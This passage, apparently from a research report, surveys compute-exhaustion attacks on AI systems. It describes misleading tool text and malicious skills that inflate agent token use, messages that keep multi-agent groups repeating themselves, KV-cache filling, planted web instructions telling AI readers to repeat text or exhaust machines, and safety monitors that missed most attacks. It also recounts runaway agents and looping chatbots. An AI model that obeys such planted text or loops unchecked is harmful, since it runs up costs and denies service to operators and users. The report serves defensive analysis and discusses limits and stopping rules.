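| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

The abstract's figure of 658 times the cost is therefore a ratio of output tokens, measured on the model with the shortest ordinary replies. The smallest ratio in either collection was 66.

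The caps limited how large the factor could get, as in the attacks on single replies. Six tool calls of 16,384 tokens each come to 98,304 tokens, and the averages in the table are 58 to 92 percent of that.

Repeating a decoy puzzle over several calls adds fewer tokens than using the misleading tool text. On ToolBench, a single OverThink-style decoy made Qwen-3-32B write 8,743 tokens, and repeating it over six calls raised this to 14,389. A handwritten version of the tool text produced 37,425 tokens, and a version refined by an automated search produced 65,273. The search also raised the success rate from 51 to 81 percent.

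Three safety monitors each flagged less than 3 percent of the attacks. Two were models that judged the full record of each run, and the third was a prompt asking the agent's own model to check for suspicious behaviour. The monitors checked for harmful or suspicious content, but the filler appeared to be a necessary part of the task.

The tests used a simulator with prepared tool results, which leaves open how an agent with more tools would respond.

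### The same attack in a working agent

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried an attack of this type in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They installed a malicious skill, a package of instructions for doing a task, and measured how many tokens three commercial models used. The table compares an ordinary request with the attack's most demanding setting, which required at least five stages.

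| Model | Ordinary input tokens | Input under attack | Input factor | Output factor | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | 4.8 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | 5.1 | $0.01 → $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | 15.6 | $0.19 → $1.01 |

The increase in output was much smaller than in *Beyond Max Tokens*, partly because some models wrote short scripts to generate the filler instead of writing it out. Gemini's output under attack was only 1,273 tokens. Most of the extra cost came from input, because OpenClaw sends the instructions for every enabled skill with each call, along with the growing history. About 90 percent of Gemini's input under attack was text the provider had already cached. The dollar figures ignore cache discounts, so they are upper bounds.

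A more expensive run isn't always a success for the attacker. Claude's conversation grew so long that OpenClaw had to compress it, and the agent didn't return the expected result, which would make the problem easier for a user to notice.

### Subtopics without end

An agent can also keep finding new work without repeating itself. Forcepoint, which sells data-security products, simulated a research agent whose source had been poisoned with long lists of related topics. The agent had instructions to investigate related topics, so every result gave it more to look up.

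SC Media reports that the agent made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10, when its calls were unlimited. It made one call, at a cost of $0.02, when it had a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow subtopics, and a circuit breaker (a rule that stops a run when the number of tasks grows too quickly).

Forcepoint capped the demonstration at 500 calls, so it doesn't show where the agent would have stopped without a limit. Forcepoint also set the price at $0.02 per call, so the $10 total is just 500 times that price and leaves out the rising cost of rereading. The tool was simulated, and Forcepoint told SC Media that it hadn't yet seen a real case of this attack. The limits worked on a source designed to expand forever, but the result doesn't show how well an agent with the same limits would do on honest research, which often needs more than one call.

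The number of calls can rise quickly in this situation. If every result suggests five new topics, the first call leads to 5 more, then 25, 125 and 625. The agent would reach 500 calls before finishing the fourth round of follow-ups. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* notes that a badly configured automation or a long session can also run up large costs by accident, without an attacker.

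### Agents that keep one another busy

When several agents work together, one agent's output can become another's input. In *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker gives one agent a message that makes it repeat the message and pass it on. An agent counts as blocked if it keeps giving the same response and no longer does useful work.

The researchers tested groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with ten trials for each setting. For comparison, they also injected a simpler instruction to repeat an action many times and ask other agents to do the same. The table shows the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten.

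| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

When every agent could see messages sent to the whole group, CORBA blocked more agents than the simpler attack in 14 of 24 settings across all three group sizes, fewer in 8 and the same number in 2. Its advantage was clearer when agents could communicate only with certain others, for example in a chain or a ring. It then blocked between 57 and 98 percent of agents and did better than the simpler attack in all 20 settings.

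In a separate test, six agents talked freely, and CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. *CORBA* describes the process as infinitely recursive, but a test of 20 turns can't establish that. The main measures were the share of agents blocked and the number of turns this took, neither of which gives an amplification factor in tokens or money. The models in the table date from early 2025 or earlier.

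*Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message that triggers its own further processing and changes as agents pass it on. The message has no end condition and can become more complex at each hop, so later hops may take more computation than earlier ones. If a 100-token message doubled in length at every hop, it would exceed 100,000 tokens after ten hops. Liang calls the resulting loop infinite, but each hop requires a new model call, which the surrounding software can refuse.

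### A stopping rule for each pattern

Agents that circle, expand into subtopics or trigger one another need different stopping rules.

| Pattern | What happens | Rule that catches it | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | An agent repeats the same action | Stop after several identical tool calls | Calls that differ slightly each time |
| Expansion | Each result leads to more topics | Limit both depth and total calls | Extra cost within the limits |
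| Mutual triggering | Agents keep responding to one another | Limit how many times agents can pass a task on | Messages that the software treats as new tasks |

A rule against identical calls wouldn't catch the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because each call appears to advance to a new stage. It also wouldn't catch Forcepoint's research agent, which looks up a different topic each time.

A depth limit alone is not enough to control expansion. If each result lists five new topics, a limit of two rounds of follow-ups allows 31 calls. But if the first result lists 1,000 topics, an agent can make 1,001 calls without going beyond the first round. A limit on the total number of calls prevents this.

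Agents that trigger each other can get past step limits that apply to each agent separately. Suppose each agent is limited to ten steps, and the count restarts with every incoming message. Two agents that exchange 1,000 messages can then take 10,000 steps without either one breaking its limit. PolicyLayer, a vendor of controls for agents, recommends watching for too many round trips between pairs of agents. That would catch two agents replying to each other, but it would miss three agents passing a task around a ring, because no pair completes a direct round trip. A counter that stays with the task and goes up each time one agent passes it to another would catch both cases, provided the software keeps the count and the agents can't reset it.

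An agent can run up a large bill even under a firm limit on calls. PolicyLayer's sample configuration stops a session at 500 tool calls. If each call counts as one turn and costs keep rising at the rate in OWASP's example, that session would cost about $630. An operator may therefore also need a budget for the whole task.

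## When does a costly input become a failed service?

An input that requires extra computation causes a service to fail when the result arrives too late to use, or when the extra work takes up capacity that other users need. You can't tell from the amplification factor alone whether this will happen. A step that normally takes a thousandth of a second can become 50 times slower without anyone noticing, but on a server that's already busy, a 20% increase in load can make users wait almost five times as long.

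### One slow stage among several

Most AI systems process an input in several stages, and an attack usually slows only one of them. For stages that run one after another, Gu and colleagues give the formula

total slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

where f is the stage's usual share of the total time and A is the factor by which the attack slows it. Suppose a system takes 100 milliseconds, 10 of them in the stage under attack. If that stage becomes 50 times slower, it takes 500 milliseconds and the total rises to 590, a slowdown of 5.9.

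In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the camera software of self-driving cars, in which a detector finds objects and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. They report average slowdowns of 453.8 times for tracking and 28.4 times for the whole pipeline. Both figures measure the extra time relative to the normal time, so they correspond to A − 1 and f(A − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives an f of about 6 percent.

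SlowTrack exploits the tracker's memory. When an object disappears, perhaps behind a lorry, the tracker keeps it on a list for a while in case it returns. The attack makes phantom objects appear in different parts of the picture and brings them back before the tracker deletes them. If the detector passes on at most 300 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost objects for 30 frames, the list can grow to about 9,000 objects, although no single frame exceeds the detector's limit. Gu and colleagues cite a test in which SlowTrack raised the average length of one tracker's list from 20.5 objects to 1,677.7.

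Results vary widely between trackers, which the average does not show. The table gives results for one set of street videos on one type of GPU. An increase of 50.9 means the extra time was 50.9 times the normal time.

| Tracker | Increase in tracking time | Increase in total time | Implied f | Total time under attack | Crashes in 20 simulated drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 225.5 | 50.9 | 23% | 1,082 ms | 19 |
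| FairMOT | 279.5 | 38.4 | 14% | 1,731 ms | 20 |
| ByteTrack | 168.7 | 9.5 | 6% | 621 ms | 17 |
| BoT-SORT | 59.1 | 25.3 | 43% | 4,101 ms | 20 |

BoT-SORT had the smallest proportional increase in tracking time but the longest total time. Its pipeline normally takes about 156 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 21 for SORT, so a smaller proportional increase added more time.

Ma and colleagues obtained the crash figures by inserting modelled delays into Baidu's Apollo driving software and running it in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the cars met at an intersection with a stop sign. The simulated car never crashed without an attack.

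The length of the delay doesn't fully explain the crashes. Phantom Sponges, the older attack on detectors, raised BoT-SORT's total time to 2,460 milliseconds but caused only 9 crashes in 20 drives. SlowTrack raised ByteTrack's total time to 621 milliseconds and caused 17 crashes. The outcome also depends on what the car does when a result is late. Gu and colleagues point out that a car programmed to stop safely would lose availability instead of colliding.

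Ma and colleagues had full access to the detector and write that it is unclear whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) later reported that an attack designed for physical conditions caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds.

### How much slowdown a deadline allows

If a system normally takes time T and has a deadline D, the slowed stage causes a missed deadline only if

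A > 1 + (D ÷ T − 1) ÷ f

If the system has twice the time it needs, D ÷ T is 2. If the stage normally takes a quarter of the total time, f is 0.25 and the threshold is 1 + 1 ÷ 0.25 = 5, so the system misses its deadline only if the stage takes more than five times as long as usual. If the stage normally takes only 6 percent of the total, the threshold rises to almost 18 times.

YOLOv5, the target of the Groundswell attack, normally spent 11 percent of its time removing overlapping boxes. By the formula, that stage would have to slow down by more than a factor of 9.7 to miss a 30-millisecond deadline, and by more than a factor of 51 to miss a 100-millisecond one. The attack slowed the stage 18-fold, enough to miss the first deadline but not the second.

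Limiting the work in a stage also limits A. If the largest possible A is below the threshold, no attack on that stage alone can cause a missed deadline. Gu and colleagues describe TrackFlood, an attack on trackers behind detectors that don't need to remove overlapping boxes. With the tracker ByteTrack, total time rose by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.3, because the detector's fixed work took most of the time. When pixels changed by at most 8 brightness levels, TrackFlood caused no missed deadlines at 33 milliseconds. Sustained misses required changes of up to 32 levels.

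These calculations treat each input separately, but delays can also accumulate from one input to the next. If a car's camera records 30 frames a second, the software has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If an attack raises the processing time to 40 milliseconds, about 20 percent over the limit, the software falls 2 seconds behind after 10 seconds of video unless it skips frames. That delay is enough to make its view of the road dangerously out of date.

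### Why a busy server fails early

A shared server can accumulate delays in the same way, even when it has spare capacity on average. The queue formula used earlier for confidence gates, W = ρ ÷ [μ(1 − ρ)], gives the average wait W for a server that can process μ requests a second and is using a share ρ of its capacity. If μ is 10, the average wait is 0.4 seconds at 80 percent of capacity and 1.9 seconds at 95 percent, so a 19 percent increase in load makes the wait 4.75 times as long.

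This formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that processing times vary in a particular way, with many short requests and few long ones. Very long requests make the wait worse than the load alone suggests. A more general result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, takes this into account:

W = λ × S₂ ÷ [2(1 − ρ)]

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second and S₂ is the average of the squared processing times. At 80 percent of capacity, the example server receives 8 requests a second that take 0.1 seconds on average, and S₂ is 0.02. If one request in 100 comes from an attacker and takes 2 seconds, the load rises to 95 percent, but S₂ triples to 0.06 and the average wait rises to about 5 seconds. Each attack request delays every request that arrives during those 2 seconds.

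When the load exceeds 100 percent of capacity, the queue keeps growing. If a server can handle 10 ordinary requests a second but receives work equivalent to 10.5, the backlog grows by one request every 2 seconds. After 10 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 30 seconds. If the attack then stops and the load returns to 8 requests a second, the server needs another two and a half minutes to clear the backlog.

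The GateDrain simulation by Gu and colleagues showed this effect near full capacity, and in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a tenth of the requests took most of the server's time. Both simulated servers handled requests one at a time. Modern language-model servers handle several at once, which affects which attacks harm other users.

### Long replies and full memory

Language-model servers commonly use continuous batching, which means they work on many replies at once and generate the next token for each. When a reply ends, a waiting request immediately takes its place, so short requests don't have to wait for a long one to finish.

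Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other users. They ran the model Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used serving program, with room for 16 simultaneous replies. Even when LoopLLM attacks made up 50 to 75 percent of requests, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer on average for the first token, and about 7 percent longer for each later token.

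The protection depends on having enough memory. The server stores intermediate values for every token it processes in a shared area called the KV cache, and keeps them until the reply ends. If the cache has room for 100,000 tokens, eight attack replies of 8,000 tokens each take up 64,000 and leave room for ordinary users, but thirteen would need 104,000, which is more than the cache can hold.

A full cache causes two kinds of delay. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue doesn't fit, even a small one behind it has to wait. If replies already in progress run out of room, the server removes the one it admitted most recently. To resume that reply later, it has to reprocess the prompt and all the tokens generated so far.

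Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze to cause both delays. It first fills the cache with long replies, then adds shorter ones near the limit to force repeated removals. The table compares other users' average wait for a first token, in seconds, under this attack and two earlier ones that sent requests at fixed intervals.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
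|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

This table shows that the earlier attacks can also cause serious delays, although the abstract calls them "largely ineffective". LoopLLM and ExtendAttack forced the server to remove replies from memory on all three models. Engorgio, another attack that lengthens replies, forced no removals and barely changed the wait. Long replies therefore seem to do little harm to other users until they fill the memory.

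On SGLang, another serving program, Gemma3-12B's users waited 267 seconds under LoopLLM and 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves memory for tokens that a reply may still need, so requests for long replies exhaust its memory budget sooner.

The main tests used one GPU and no limit on each user's share of the memory. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight GPUs without strengthening the attack, the larger memory neutralised it. Busy periods help the attack because legitimate requests already fill part of the cache. In tests with realistic traffic, the attack cost about 40 percent less.

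### Choosing the costliest path

Some systems send one model's output to several others, which need different amounts of computation. For example, the detector in a traffic camera system may send images of people to a face recogniser and images of cars to a licence-plate reader. In one such system, reading a plate takes 332 billion arithmetic operations and recognising a face takes about 10 billion, so a falsely detected car causes about 32 times as much work as a falsely detected person.

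*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used such differences to choose its targets. It estimates how much extra work an attack could cause along each path, then alters the picture to send as many objects as possible down the most computationally demanding one. On a system for monitoring expressways, AESOP multiplied the number of operations by 2,407, compared with 117 for the best attack aimed only at the detector under the same limit on pixel changes. AESOP increased total time 263-fold, from 0.022 to 5.8 seconds.

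A processing path that requires fewer operations can take longer. On a simpler traffic system, phantom cars multiplied operations by 983 and total time by 87, while phantom people multiplied operations by 336 and total time by 305. Li and colleagues explain that the system handled many small face-recognition jobs largely one after another, with some overhead for each, while the GPU processed the larger plate-reading jobs efficiently.

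An attack on a smart-home system that ends in a language model raised the reported number of operations 870-fold but only doubled the total time, from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds. Li and colleagues conclude that the computing bill could grow 100 to 1,000 times while users notice only a few seconds' delay. But their count for ordinary input, 3.25 billion operations, appears to leave out the language model. The only language model named in their hardware description has 70 billion parameters and would need roughly 140 billion operations per token. If it wrote 100 tokens, the attack would increase the whole system's operations by only about a fifth.

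All these results come from systems with untrained models, which are suitable for comparing computational load but not accuracy, so Li and colleagues also built a traffic system from trained models and tested it on ten pictures. The attack raised the number of plate-reading jobs from 6 to 9,315 and cut throughput from 0.578 pictures a second to 0.006. In a separate test with 100 pictures, altering just one reduced throughput by about half.

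Limiting the queues between the models to 100 items and processing jobs in groups of 16 restored throughput to 0.354 pictures a second, but the system discarded 96.7 percent of the detections. Most of these were phantoms, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many real cars the system missed. But the queue doesn't distinguish real cars from phantoms, and Li and colleagues expect it to discard real cars at a similar rate. An operator who watched only throughput would see a partial recovery while the system failed to record most of the traffic.

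### What the attacker pays

An attacker has to pay to develop an input and then to deliver it. If one input works n times,

cost per delivery = development cost ÷ n + cost of one request

Suppose an attacker searches for a prompt by sending 1,000 trial requests to a paid service, and the replies average 5,000 tokens. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the search costs $7.50. If the finished prompt produces 10,000 tokens, each use costs another 1.5 cents. Including the search, the average cost per use is 76.5 cents over ten uses and 2.25 cents over 1,000. An operator who blocks the prompt after a few uses therefore makes the attack much more expensive per use, even if each request remains cheap.

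An attacker can avoid paying for queries during development by optimising a prompt on their own copy of a model. The main expense is then electricity, but the prompt may not work on the target. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary-language requests for very long answers cost 100 to 500 times less to prepare than optimised prompts and produced replies of comparable length.

An attack can cost far more under per-token billing than under a flat fee. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription allows 100 messages a day, and each attack message produces 20,000 tokens. A subscriber who sends 100 attack messages a day for 30 days still pays $20, while a customer billed $10 per million tokens pays $600 for the same output.

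Per-token billing charges attackers for their own tokens but not for the delays they cause. In the tests on Gemma3-12B, Fill and Squeeze cost 67 cents per run and raised other users' average wait from 0.13 seconds to 98 seconds. LoopLLM cost 71 cents and raised it to only 3.5 seconds. Attackers also don't pay for the extra work when the server removes another user's reply from memory and has to process it again.

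## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

AI systems have run into costly loops in real use, without any attacker. Website owners also set traps that waste AI crawlers' time. People have planted text on live web pages to make AI systems do pointless work, but nobody has shown that it succeeded. As of early October 2026, there was no confirmed public case of an attacker exhausting an AI service with crafted inputs. Older software that scans files and web traffic has a longer record of such failures, some caused by attacks and others by accident.

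### Files that expand when a scanner opens them

A virus scanner has to open compressed files because malware can hide inside them. Compression replaces repetition with a short instruction, so a million zeros become little more than "write zero a million times". A decompression bomb is a small file made almost entirely of such instructions. The usual zip method can shrink data at most about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte file can expand to about 10 gigabytes. An archive can also contain other archives, and each layer multiplies the total. The best-known example, 42.zip, is 42 kilobytes and would expand to about 4.5 petabytes, a hundred billion times its size, if a scanner opened every layer.

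Such files have circulated since the early 2000s, and public vulnerability databases list scanners that ran out of memory or disk space while processing them. Those entries show that the files work against poorly protected scanners, but not how often attackers have sent them. Scanners now commonly cap the total size, the number of files and the depth of nesting. A scanner that reaches a cap must block the file or let it through unchecked, so an attacker may exceed the cap on purpose to try to get malware past the scanner.

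### The Cloudflare outage of 2019

On 2 July 2019, websites that relied on Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters web traffic, showed visitors error pages for up to 27 minutes. Cloudflare's filter compares each web request with thousands of rules that describe known attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) attributes the outage to a rule that an engineer released at 13:42 UTC. The rule contained a badly written regular expression, a pattern that specifies what text to look for. Checking ordinary requests against that pattern used all the capacity of every processor core handling web traffic on Cloudflare's network worldwide.

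Staff first suspected a new type of attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the problem to their own filter. They switched the filter off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later.

The critical part of the pattern amounts to "any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text". Either of the first two parts can be empty, and each takes as many characters as it can. When the rest of the pattern doesn't fit, the software goes back and tries a different division, which is called backtracking. On the three-character string x=x, it makes six attempts:

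| Attempt | First part takes | Second part takes | Left for the equals sign | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x=x | nothing | nothing | No |
| 2 | x= | x | nothing | No |
| 3 | x= | nothing | x | No |
| 4 | x | =x | nothing | No |
| 5 | x | = | x | No |
| 6 | x | nothing | =x | Yes |

Counting every small operation, this takes 23 steps. Graham-Cumming reports 33 steps for x=xx, 45 for x=xxx, and 555 when 20 x's follow the equals sign. All four figures fit the formula

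steps = n² + 7n + 15

where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. With 1,000 of them, the formula gives about a million steps.

Text that doesn't match can take even longer. A string of 20 x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, because the software tries every possible division and then starts again from each later character. The number of steps for such strings grows roughly with the cube of their length, so 1,000 characters would take hundreds of millions of steps. These computations would all end, as would those caused by colliding keys in a hash table, but they take too long for a web server.

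A few weeks earlier, a rewrite meant to reduce the filter's processor use had mistakenly removed a protection that would have limited the processor time used by such patterns. Cloudflare's automated tests checked whether the rules blocked and admitted the right requests, but not how much processor time they used. The new rule was in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the filter still evaluated it on every request. Cloudflare normally released software in stages, but it sent filter rules everywhere within seconds to respond quickly to new threats.

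The outage also made the repair harder. Staff had trouble reaching their own control panel because its login system ran on the network that had failed.

Cloudflare then restored the protection, inspected all 3,868 rules and planned to replace the pattern-matching software. The replacement uses an approach that Ken Thompson published in 1968. It tracks all possible positions in the pattern at the same time and reads each character only once, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

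Graham-Cumming's account is the strongest evidence of a real failure in this area. It comes from the company that had the outage, gives times and measurements, and lists the company's own mistakes. The filter wasn't an AI model, but the account shows how ordinary inputs can bring down a large service when a component has no limit on its computation.

### Accidents with AI

In a more recent accident, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions, without any attacker. The case comes from a report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google.

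These figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.33 each. That would be unusual for one agent calling a language model, since a call normally takes seconds and costs cents. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, even the most expensive attack session cost $3.40. The accounting agent may have run many tasks in parallel, or its calls may have gone to other paid services. Help Net Security doesn't say which, and it doesn't name the company or explain what started the loop. The case is therefore better evidence of how much an unchecked agent can spend than of what makes an agent loop.

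Chatbots have also looped in public. In August 2025, users posted replies in which Google's Gemini failed at a task and then repeatedly called itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, confirmed the fault, calling it an "infinite looping" bug that Google was working to fix. "Infinite" may only mean that the text repeated until it reached a limit or a user stopped it.

A month later, people noticed that asking ChatGPT and other chatbots for the seahorse emoji could produce a long run of failed corrections. There is no seahorse emoji, so the request assumes something false. The chatbots often wrote that the emoji existed, printed a fish or a horse, wrote that this was wrong, and printed another emoji.

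A likely explanation is that a model can represent the idea of a seahorse emoji internally but has no token for it, so it picks a similar symbol. Once the wrong symbol is in the text, a correction becomes the likely continuation, and the next attempt fails for the same reason.

This is a rare public example of an ill-posed question causing something close to a loop. Most of the evidence is screenshots, though, and people tend to post the most extreme replies. The screenshots don't show how often the question had this effect or how much extra computation it caused. In many of them, the model eventually stopped trying or said that the emoji didn't exist.

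### Mazes for AI crawlers

Some website owners deliberately waste the resources of AI companies. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages by following links from one page to the next, for example to gather training text for language models. Many ignore site owners' requests to stay away, and their traffic can burden small sites.

Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, gives web crawlers an endless supply of generated pages, each with links to more. If every page has ten links, a crawler that follows them all for five rounds fetches 111,111 pages. Nepenthes also sends each page slowly. At ten seconds a page, a crawler that fetches one page at a time would collect only 8,640 a day. Site owners can add meaningless text to the pages to try to spoil any model trained on them.

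The maze has no last page, but a crawler can leave at any time, for example by limiting the number of pages it fetches per site. A crawler also does little work on each page, and the maze uses a language model's computation only if someone later trains the model on the pages or has an agent read them. Generating the pages also uses the site owner's processor time. Nepenthes can't distinguish AI crawlers from those of search engines, and its developer warns that a site using it may disappear from search results.

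Cloudflare introduced a commercial version, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. It adds hidden links that lead suspected crawlers to AI-generated pages. Cloudflare prepares these pages in advance, so serving them takes little computation. It bases them on real scientific facts to avoid spreading false information. The links also help Cloudflare identify crawlers, because a human visitor is unlikely to follow several of them into irrelevant text.

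When Cloudflare announced the feature, it wrote that AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1 percent of the total. That figure doesn't measure the maze's effect, and neither Cloudflare nor the developer of Nepenthes appears to have published a controlled measurement of how much time or money crawler operators lose to the mazes.

### Planted text on live web pages

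Other traps target AI systems that read pages on a user's behalf. In April 2026, Google described a search for web pages containing hidden instructions to AI systems. The search covered Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Software looked for phrases typical of such instructions, Gemini judged whether they were out of place, and people checked the results.

One site tried to lure AI readers to a second page that keeps sending text until one side disconnects, so the stream is unbounded in the strict sense. But the software that downloads a page usually gives up after a certain time or amount of data, possibly before the language model receives anything. The download would then fail without causing endless computation by the model. Google suggests that the site's owner may have wanted to waste resources or cause timeouts, but it didn't report any measured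 effect.

Google classed this page as an attempt to deter AI agents, not as a malicious attack. It also found 32 percent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. That category covers attempts to steal data or damage computers, so the increase doesn't show that attempts to waste computation are becoming more common.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two other kinds of planted text. One is an instruction for an AI reader to repeat a word or sentence thousands of times, which Unit 42 rates as low severity. A cap on reply length would limit the waste. The other, which Unit 42 rates as critical, is meant to make an agent run commands that exhaust the resources of the computer it runs on. This is an old attack on operating systems, now delivered through planted text, and it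 doesn't require the model itself to do much extra work.

Unit 42 based these ratings on what the attackers seemed to want, because it had little information about which attempts succeeded. Its findings are good evidence that people are trying such attacks on the open web, but they include no reports of a service slowing down or of what an attack cost a victim.

### No confirmed malicious case

The best-documented large attacks on AI accounts did not rely on inputs that trap the system in endless computation. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker gained access to a company's AI account and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before rate limits slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike believes that many of these requests came from the attacker's own customers, who were using the victim's account. Those customers would have wanted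 useful answers, so the attacker had no reason to make individual requests wasteful, and the cost came from the number of requests.

Criminals have also used malicious skills for OpenClaw, the delivery route that Dong, Lu and colleagues tested in *Clawdrain*. But the ones VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found in February 2026 installed software for stealing data or controlling the victim's computer, according to Help Net Security, and weren't designed to run up token costs.

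This may reflect attackers' financial incentives. Stolen data and access are worth money, while wasting someone else's computation earns nothing unless the attacker can demand a ransom or benefits from a competitor's trouble. An attacker who only wants to shut a service down can also rent an ordinary flood of requests without understanding the model. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) likewise states that the most pressing problems are rarely new attacks specific to AI.

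Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because the replies can be correct and each request can look like an honest but difficult question. If a company's AI bill averages $100,000 a month and normally varies by 10 percent, an attack that adds $5,000 would be hard to distinguish from a busy month. In comments quoted by SC Media, Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint, which simulated the runaway research agent, writes that security teams rarely watch cloud bills, while finance departments rarely examine prompts or the design of agents.

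A company that discovers such an attack may have little reason to publish it. Many laws require companies to disclose leaks of personal data, but fewer require them to disclose a slow service or a high bill. When customers pay a flat fee, the model's provider may be the only one who could notice an attack.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that hidden attacks are rare, though none of this shows that they are common. Nor does the lack of cases show that such attacks can't work, since Shumailov and colleagues slowed Microsoft's translator, a live commercial service, in a test.

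### How official and industry lists classify the threat

The NIST taxonomy classes these attacks as a threat to availability, and OWASP's list puts them in the broader category of "unbounded consumption". MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has separate entries for different attacker aims. "Denial of AI Service" covers attempts to slow or stop a system, including with inputs that require a lot of useless computation. "Cost Harvesting" covers attempts to raise the victim's running costs, and mentions sponge examples.

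An entry in such a catalogue shows that experts consider an attack possible, often because researchers have demonstrated it, but not that criminals have used it. There are also thousands of published vulnerabilities in which software fails to control its use of resources. These are stronger evidence in one respect, because each concerns a flaw in a particular product, but people often find and report such flaws before anyone exploits them.

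OWASP moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth place in 2026, which doesn't necessarily mean that attacks had increased, because the ranking depends mostly on votes. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, practitioners' votes made up 75 percent of the weight and incident records 25 percent. A risk that scored 8 out of 10 in the votes and 2 in the incident records would have a combined score of 6.5, and would rank above a risk that scored 6 in both.

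This was the first edition to use incident data. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort into categories. Mend.io attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the votes, as companies began to see the cost on their invoices. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) says OWASP attributes the rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem. Both explanations could be true without an increase in attacks, and accidents or heavy legitimate use can also cause unexpectedly large invoices.

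A risk's rank on the list can differ greatly from its rank by incident count. OWASP again put prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP argues that public counts understate this risk because companies work hard to prevent such attacks. The same could be true of unbounded consumption, but we can't tell from its rank. Even a full count of incidents in that category wouldn't show how many involved crafted inputs unless it separated them from floods, stolen accounts and runaway agents.

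## What limits the damage, and at what price?

Only a cap enforced from outside the model puts a firm upper limit on the computation an input can cause. Statistical stopping rules, training for shorter reasoning and requests to be brief can lower the average, but a single input may still keep the model running until it reaches the cap. Caps also affect honest users. In one simulation, a set of limits cut honest users' 99th-percentile latency during an attack from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But users who hadn't logged in were denied the better of two models on half of their legitimate requests for it.

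### From firm limits to polite requests

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced cap | A maximum for whatever it counts | Anything it doesn't count |
| Statistical stopping rule | A limited error rate on questions like those used to set it | The length of any single reply |
| Training for shorter reasoning | Nothing, though the average usually falls | Inputs unlike the training examples |
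| Instruction to be brief | Nothing | Whether the model follows it |

Ordinary software can enforce a cap by counting tokens and stopping the model at the limit, so no wording in the prompt can raise the limit. Providers commonly let customers set a maximum output length for each request, and the Qwen3 models also accept a separate budget for reasoning. However, some legitimate replies need more tokens than the cap allows. A cap of 8,192 tokens weakened the ReasoningBomb attack, but it would also cut off replies to some ordinary competition mathematics problems, since these replies averaged 11,926 tokens.

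A stopping rule is meant to avoid this by ending the reasoning once more of it is unlikely to help. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B had to work out someone's age in ten years. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When the researchers interrupted it earlier and asked for an answer, it gave 99 at the start (the person's present age), 112 after 256 tokens, and the correct 109 from 512 tokens on. Stopping at 512 tokens would have saved about half the reasoning, but stopping at 256 would have produced a wrong answer.

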